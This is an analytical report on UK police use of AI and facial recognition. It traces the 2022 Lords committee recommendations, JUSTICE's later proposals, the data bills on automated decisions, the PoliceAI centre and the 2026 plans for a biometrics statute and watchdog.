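The government's broadest argument was that Parliament sets the legal framework and chief constables decide which technologies to use within it. Chief constables answer to their police and crime commissioner and to several regulators. Sharpe listed the police inspectorate, the Information Commissioner's Office, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the police complaints system.

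This arrangement has the advantage that local people can vote out a commissioner who lets the force misuse technology. Hunt doubted that it worked, saying commissioners lacked the expertise to supervise these tools and, given the turnout at some elections, the authority to do so. Hamwee thought Sharpe's list of institutions only confirmed how confusing the system was. Some people close to policing also wanted more central direction. Rick Muir, director of the Police Foundation think tank, told Tech Monitor that forces were having to create their own framework "on the hoof".

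The government objected to statutory ethics committees because their members are unelected. Malthouse had gone further and suggested that Parliament was the national ethics committee. Hamwee doubted that Parliament was qualified, and said that existing ethics bodies did not try to override elected officials. Hamwee's answer is good if the committees only advise, as in the West Midlands, but the government's objection would be serious if they could veto a deployment.

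Malthouse had also told the committee that "all this stuff is testable in court". Hamwee replied that a court hears a case only if somebody has the determination and money to bring it, and then rules on that case alone. Sharpe conceded that going to court was "resource-intensive" and recommended complaining to a regulator instead.

The two sides also disagreed about the Bridges case. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who wanted a moratorium on live facial recognition, said the technology still lacked a proper legal basis. Sharpe called the case "a compliance failure by South Wales Police" and said the court had confirmed that existing law let the police use the technology. He was right that the judges did not demand a new Act, but they had faulted the rules themselves, so the problem went beyond one force failing to follow them. The College of Policing had since published guidance on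 whom forces could look for and where, which Clement-Jones regarded as the police "marking their own homework".

Chakrabarti wanted Parliament to regulate algorithms as it had regulated arrests and searches in the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. The committee proposed an Act of general principles, which did not require Parliament to pass a law for every new gadget, something Malthouse had argued in January it could not do. The government still refused, but a later policing minister, Sarah Jones (2025), promised "a clearer legal framework" for facial recognition in *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement*.

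### The points JUSTICE had raised

There is no record of JUSTICE commenting on the response, and nobody mentioned the organisation in the debate, but the government's arguments affect several points that JUSTICE had put to the Law Commission. The government conceded that the public should know about the systems the police use, but refused to make disclosure compulsory. It saw no need to strengthen equality law, which JUSTICE had wanted the Law Commission to examine. The government also did not answer JUSTICE's earlier call to abolish the Gangs Matrix. Hamwee mentioned the database in her speech, but Sharpe did not.

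JUSTICE and the government disagreed most about the distinction between solely automated decisions and those an official approves. JUSTICE saw it as a gap in the law, whereas the government found it reassuring and, according to Computing, wrote that automation which supports a decision is "very different from automated decision making". Hamwee took the same view as JUSTICE, telling the Lords that clicking a button was not enough if the official assumed the computer was always right. Sharpe answered with a point nobody had disputed, that the decision to arrest would always remain with the officer.

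Malthouse had accepted JUSTICE's point about trusting computers too much, and blamed the Post Office convictions on a belief that technology "could not get it wrong". But neither he nor Sharpe proposed changing the presumptions about computer evidence that JUSTICE wanted investigated.

Malthouse assumed that a defendant could call an expert witness, but Lord Hope of Craighead, a retired judge, described an appeal he had heard years earlier from a man convicted on the basis of a primitive form of facial recognition. Problems with legal aid had prevented the man from getting an expert to challenge it. The appeal judges decided that this was a miscarriage of justice and set the conviction aside. He had expert help at the retrial, and the second jury also convicted him. Sharpe did not say who would pay for the expert in such a case, and the regulators he recommended cannot overturn a conviction.

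## JUSTICE's later proposals and government policy, 2023 to 2026

Part of the government's defence in 2022 was that a person always makes the final decision, but it soon tried to relax the rules on fully automated decisions. JUSTICE opposed both bills that contained this change, and later developed far more specific proposals on police technology than any it is known to have made in 2021. The government also changed its position. During 2026 it opened a national centre for police AI and promised a statute and a watchdog for facial recognition, but the bill had not reached Parliament by mid-November.

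### Automated decisions in two data bills

People in Britain had a legal right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Clause 14 of the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would have kept this right only for decisions that used "special category" data, which covers sensitive subjects such as ethnicity, health and biometrics. An organisation could have automated any other decision if it informed the person affected and let them respond, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

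JUSTICE urged peers to remove the clause. It argued in *Briefing on Clause 14 Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (No. 2)* (2024) that a system can discriminate without using any special category data. An address can indicate a person's likely ethnicity, and the list of special categories leaves out sex. Among its examples was COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending to help with sentencing. COMPAS does not use race as an input, but the news organisation ProPublica found that it was more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk. COMPAS is an imperfect example of a fully automated decision because it only informs the sentence, but it shows that leaving race out of the data does not prevent bias.

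JUSTICE also objected that the safeguards would apply only after the decision, when someone might already have been harmed, and that the victim would then have to complain. It quoted the committee's 2022 report when discussing the biases that systems absorb from old data. This shows that JUSTICE used the committee's work, but it is not evidence that the committee used JUSTICE's.

JUSTICE and the Public Law Project also sent peers a joint briefing supporting amendments from Lord Clement-Jones that would have made the algorithmic transparency standard a legal requirement for public bodies. The committee had recommended this two years earlier.

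The bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 general election. The new government revived the change in clause 80 of another bill. In its briefing *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025), JUSTICE asked MPs to reject the clause for much the same reasons. This time JUSTICE also supported public registers that would cover systems that influence an official's decision without making it. These registers would have helped close the gap JUSTICE had described to the Law Commission in 2021.

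Other clauses would let the police disregard most data protection principles, including accuracy, when national security required it. JUSTICE accepted that the police must sometimes stop suspects from seeing their files, but wanted the files to be accurate. It imagined a woman investigated along with a suspected terrorist group who says she is a victim of trafficking. Officers could profile her automatically from inaccurate data, and she would have no right to know that they had used the exemption.

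The bill became law later in 2025. That December, Ellen Lefley, a senior lawyer at JUSTICE, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, that a person now had a right to information about a solely automated decision, but no equivalent right if a human took part in it (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). The barrister Louise Hooper said at the same hearing that the transparency standard had become mandatory, but that public bodies were not using it properly and had left some algorithms out. She wanted Parliament to put the standard in statute.

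### The 2025 framework

Between its briefings on the two bills, JUSTICE (2025) published *AI in our Justice System*, by Sophia Adams Bhatti and Lefley. It proposed a framework for the whole justice system based on human rights and the rule of law. Adams Bhatti and Lefley first worked out what counts as "justice AI" and who is responsible for it.

Lefley explained much of this thinking to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. She wanted public bodies to start with a problem in a service and then consider whether AI could help solve it. She thought the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published the same month as the framework, did the opposite. She also argued that statistical tools generalise about groups, whereas the law requires a decision about a person to take account of that person's circumstances. This is a serious objection to relying on a risk score alone, but it doesn't rule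 out an officer using one as part of the evidence.

Lefley compared responsibility for AI to the law on knives, which bans the manufacture of some knives, restricts who can buy others and punishes people who misuse them. She similarly wanted developers, sellers and users of AI to have separate legal duties. The committee had found in 2022 that nobody could say who was accountable when a police tool failed. Lefley's approach would at least prevent a supplier from leaving all the blame with the police.

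### The report on policing

JUSTICE published its main work on the subject, *AI in policing: International lessons and domestic solutions*, on 2 December 2025. The report combined research on other countries with an analysis of England and Wales, and examined what has to be in place for police AI to be trustworthy, worth the money and compatible with human rights. In it, JUSTICE recognised real benefits, such as translation and faster analysis of digital evidence, and was no more hostile to police technology in general than it had been in 2021.

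Much of the foreign evidence concerns products that did not do what their sellers promised. Utah signed a $20.7 million contract with the company Banjo for a crime-detection system, but auditors later found that the system lacked the advertised AI, according to The Justice Gap's *Charity urges reform to curb police ‘AI wild west’*. A company claimed that its gunshot detector was 97% accurate, but an independent review put the figure at 14%. Figures that far apart probably measure different things, just as the Metropolitan Police's rate of false matches was very different when calculated as a share of alerts rather than of faces. A police force choosing a product needs somebody to explain which figure matters, and the seller has little reason to do so.

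American police have used AI to draft statements from body-worn camera audio, and one such tool invented an officer who was not at the scene, according to JUSTICE's *New standards body needed to stop ‘AI wild west’ in policing* (2025). Prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle, suspended the use of AI-drafted police reports. Transcription software has made up the race of speakers. In the Netherlands, a system for finding fraudsters learned to stereotype people by nationality, and many families fell into severe financial hardship without a fair chance to challenge it.

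These cases cannot show how often tools fail in Britain, but they support JUSTICE's narrower argument that police forces should not rely on suppliers' claims. Lefley told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that British forces often did. The 43 forces in England and Wales had no central facility for testing tools on police data and were writing their own policies on live facial recognition. She called this "a complete wild west", close to the phrase the Lords committee had used in 2022.

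JUSTICE drew five lessons from the research. Tools have to work in the setting where the police use them, and the people overseeing them need enough knowledge and support to disagree with the tools' output. Forces should evaluate a tool before and after they deploy it. The law should set limits and provide redress, and the public should have a say. JUSTICE concluded that England and Wales lacked an independent central organisation to bring this about, and recommended that the government create one.

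### How JUSTICE's standards body compares with the committee's

Both bodies would be independent and set compulsory standards, but they would enforce them differently. The committee wanted its body to test every tool itself, and forces would not be allowed to use one that failed. In JUSTICE's summary, the body would help forces to test tools and ensure that the standards are included in what forces buy from private companies. The Justice Gap describes this as a "kitemark" system, so the two schemes may be closer in practice than they look, although the committee's version gives a clearer power to block a bad product.

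An advantage of JUSTICE's version is that its standards would apply to governance as well as to the technology, so they could deal with who may use a tool and how officers should treat the results. In 2022 the government had objected that a certificate might lead forces to stop thinking about whether a particular use was appropriate, and rules about use answer that objection better than a laboratory test does.

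The body would put its standards in statutory codes of practice, as the Forensic Science Regulator does. The committee had wanted a new Act supported by detailed regulations, which ministers would normally write. Lefley told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that passing an Act for every new technology would take too long. She pointed to the codes under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act, the law Chakrabarti had recommended as a model in 2022. Codes are faster but give elected politicians less control, which is partly why JUSTICE wanted the body to include a permanent citizens' panel or assembly. The committee had left most questions of legitimacy to local ethics committees.

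Alex Murray, who led on AI for the National Police Chiefs' Council, backed a central body in JUSTICE's press release and warned of "fragmented approaches and inconsistent safeguards". In 2022, ministers had presented central control as a threat to chief constables' freedom to innovate. That argument became harder to make once the chiefs' own lead on AI called for national standards.

### PoliceAI

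The following month, the government announced a different national body from the one JUSTICE had asked for. Its policing white paper of 26 January 2026 proposed a National Centre for AI in Policing, known as PoliceAI, as part of a £115 million, three-year investment in AI and automation. The centre launched in June with a promise that AI could free up 3,000 officers for front-line work, according to IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026).

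The government now argued that evaluating AI models once nationally was better than leaving the work to each force, or to nobody. Baroness Sanderson had said much the same in the 2022 debate. A government factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes a laboratory that will test and benchmark commercial and open-source models, so that chief officers know more about a tool before they buy it. The laboratory will also run a "sandbox" where the police can try out a model and adjust it before using it in operations. This largely deals with Malthouse's worry that compulsory testing would prevent early trials.

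However, PoliceAI cannot stop a force from using a tool. Chief officers still decide which tools to use, and according to the factsheet, the centre will not make ethical judgements. A force could therefore buy a tool that had performed badly in the laboratory. The centre is part of the College of Policing and will later move into a new National Police Service. The Home Office funds it and sets its yearly objectives, one of which is to help forces adopt AI rapidly. Murray became its interim director.

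JUSTICE's *Policing White Paper* (2026) welcomed the proposal but insisted that the centre must be independent to hold the police to account. The objection is strong, because staff whose job is to spread the technology will find it awkward to publish evidence that forces should stop using it, even if their testing is excellent.

PoliceAI will also run a public register of the AI that police forces use. Each entry should explain what a tool does, why the force uses it, what the risks are and how the force reduces them. The government "expects" every chief constable to complete the register and has promised to act if they do not, but has not said how. In 2022 it refused to make disclosure compulsory, so this is a considerable change, even without a statute.

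The register's usefulness will depend on a disclosure policy that officials are agreeing with police leaders. According to the factsheet, officials expect the policy to follow the exemptions in freedom of information law. JUSTICE had complained in 2021 that public bodies used those exemptions to protect private companies' programs, and the register could omit the same information. JUSTICE also wanted the centre to publish evaluations and impact assessments alongside the register.

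Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* reported that the first version was due in autumn 2026. Temitope Lawal and colleagues at Northumbria University had meanwhile tried to map the AI used across criminal justice and found that no single place held the information, much as McCartney had suspected in 2021.

### A law for facial recognition

Two days after JUSTICE published its report on policing, the Home Office opened its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025). It proposed a single regulator that would build on the work of the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator.

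In its reply, JUSTICE (2026) proposed that the police should be unable to use these technologies unless they met strict conditions in statute. This stopped short of the outright ban that Liberty and Big Brother Watch had wanted in 2021. Each use would have to be necessary, proportionate and aimed at serious harm. The police would also need reasonable suspicion connected to the particular deployment, including the location and the watchlist. An independent authority would have to approve the riskiest uses, such as live facial recognition, in advance. JUSTICE wanted the law to rule out methods without a scientific basis. It also wanted the law to cover councils, benefits and tax officials, and private companies that use the technology for law enforcement in places such as shops.

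The white paper had promised 40 new vans with live facial recognition cameras. JUSTICE asked the government to pause them until the consultation was over. Lord Alton, chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, also asked the Home Secretary in the committee's letter *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) whether wider use should wait for the new law. The policing minister had just told him that the existing rules were "complicated, inflexible and difficult to understand".

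The government announced its decisions on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) sets out plans for a statute to govern how the police and other public bodies use facial recognition, other biometrics and comparable tools. A new independent watchdog will take over and expand the existing oversight roles. It will monitor compliance and, in extreme cases, could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. Police use will have to be proportionate and based on intelligence that wanted people could be in the area. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that the tools must undergo independent testing for bias by age, sex and race.

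The government's announcement included much of what JUSTICE had asked for, including a statute, an independent regulator, injunctions and testing for bias. But the government will write the code of practice in consultation with the regulator, whereas JUSTICE wanted the regulator to write it. The announcement does not require independent approval in advance or limit the technology to cases of serious harm. The government also did not pause the use of the vans, and is spending £11 million to triple the number available.

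Requiring reasonable suspicion could make a large practical difference. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching court orders or notification rules. The Home Office presented this as a success, and catching the seven was clearly in the public interest. The police did not arrest the other 79 for any breach. Under JUSTICE's proposal, officers would probably have needed a better reason to put them on the watchlist than their presence on the register.

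The government also cited a trial of fixed cameras in Croydon that led to 173 arrests in about six months. The Metropolitan Police reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but without a comparison with similar areas, nobody can tell how much of the fall in crime the cameras caused.

The accuracy of retrospective facial recognition, which compares recorded images with police photographs, is still disputed. After the National Physical Laboratory's tests, Lefley told MPs and peers that the software was a hundred times less accurate for black women than for white women. The Joint Committee on Human Rights cited Liberty as reporting a similar gap in false matches between Asian and white faces, but only at certain settings. The police can choose these settings, which determine how similar two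 faces must be before the software reports a match. The policing minister told the Joint Committee that a replacement algorithm "can be used at settings" without significant bias, and Lord Alton asked whether forces would have to use those settings. By November the Home Office was describing the new algorithm simply as "without bias". Forces can start to introduce it in 2027.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supported the plans but listed many gaps. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, who would decide whether a technology was acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The answers should come in the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not introduced when he wrote on 17 November. Eight days later, the Commons Home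 Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced another investigation of technology in policing, including whether it delivers the benefits that forces expect.

### The 2022 recommendations in December 2026

| Recommendation | What the government has done |
|---|---|
| Compulsory register | Promised a police register, without a statutory duty to complete it |
| National body to certify tools | Created PoliceAI, which tests tools but cannot forbid them, and promised a watchdog for biometrics |
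| New Act with detailed rules | Promised one for biometrics and similar technologies, with a code of practice |
| Duty of candour | Announced no such duty |
| Moratoriums | Announced none, though a court could stop a force that breaks the new rules |
| Compulsory training | Left user training to chief officers, with guidance from PoliceAI |
| Statutory ethics committees | Left ethical decisions to chief officers |
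| Simpler oversight | Promised to merge existing roles into the new watchdog |

The government has gone furthest on facial recognition. A program that scores suspects or drafts statements would probably fall outside the new law unless it used biometric or similar technology. PoliceAI could only advise on such a program. JUSTICE's proposed standards body would cover all of these tools.

JUSTICE's list of its technology publications, which runs to 12 November, contains no response to the Home Office's announcement. Going by what it asked for earlier in the year, JUSTICE would still object to the vans, the lack of advance approval and PoliceAI's dependence on the Home Office.

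Lefley, speaking for JUSTICE, also objected that the police have no obligation to tell defendants when they have used retrospective facial recognition in a case. She told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that only one case about police facial recognition had come to court, because judicial review is expensive and difficult. The following February, according to the Joint Committee's letter, the Guardian reported that police had arrested an Asian man over a burglary 100 miles away because of a facial recognition error.

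JUSTICE is now advising on mock trials with AI evidence and studying how AI could help prosecutors decide what material to share with the defence. PoliceAI has made software for that task one of its first-year priorities. If the software misses the record of a facial recognition search, the defence may not know to ask for it.
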